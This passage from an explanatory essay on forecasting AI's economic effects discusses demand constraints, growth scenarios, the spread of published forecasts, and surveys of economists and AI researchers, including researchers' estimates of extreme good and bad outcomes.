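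Weak demand could also hold back growth. If AI pushes down wages, workers will have less to spend, and companies may not be able to sell everything the machines could make. One reply is that the income will go to the owners of the machines, who can spend it or use it to build more machines, and investment drives the economy in most models of explosive growth. But if owners expect few customers, they may hold cash or delay investing, which could cause a slump even with excellent technology. GATE can't test this, because its planner always consumes or invests everything the economy produces. Governments could respond by sending money to households, so weak demand seems more likely to interrupt rapid growth than to prevent it permanently.

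Data from the next few years may not show whether AI causes a one-time rise in what the economy can produce or a lasting increase in its growth rate. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls this the critical question. If companies take ten years to adopt AI and output ends up 20 percent higher, growth would be nearly two percentage points faster throughout that decade, and only afterwards would it become clear that the increase was temporary.

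### Scenarios and surveys that begin with "if"

Forecasters can describe what would follow from several levels of AI capability without predicting which one will occur. Anthropic has published three such scenarios for the economy up to 2030. In the "modest" one, American output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and in the "substantial" one it is 8.3 percent higher. The third describes extreme change. Anthropic chose the settings so that the scenarios would roughly cover the range of others' published forecasts, so the agreement between its figures and theirs is not independent evidence for either.

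AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual economic growth over the next decade. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, after ten years it would be about 23 percent larger under the lowest forecast and 16 times its current size under the highest. The article attributes the gap to three assumptions whose implications people can already test. Those tests could help with forecasts up to 2035, but they would help less with later years, when other assumptions start to matter, such as the height of any limit to growth.

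Surveys of economists give a narrower range, partly because of how the questions were asked. In the most thorough survey of growth up to 2100 that Davidson could find in 2021, the average forecast was for growth of 2.1 percent a year per person, and every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that average growth would stay below 5 percent. But the questions did not cover what would happen if AI could do all human work. Participants saw growth rates for the twentieth century, with no mention of the acceleration before that. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. Their answers are good evidence that economists expected the usual pattern to continue, but little evidence of what they would expect if it broke.

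In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent thought there was a 20 percent chance that technological progress worldwide would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80 percent chance that it would do so within thirty. The median chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within thirty. When the survey was repeated in 2022, the latter estimate was 60 percent. So the typical respondent expected enormous change after human-level AI, but over decades.

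These answers can't be checked on a fixed date because the period they cover begins only when their condition is met. The respondents were experts in building AI systems, which doesn't make them experts in how societies use them. Technological progress could also increase tenfold whether people flourish or lose control of the world.

Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and 68 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones. Many individual researchers therefore treated both extreme scenarios on the Dallas Fed's chart as real possibilities.
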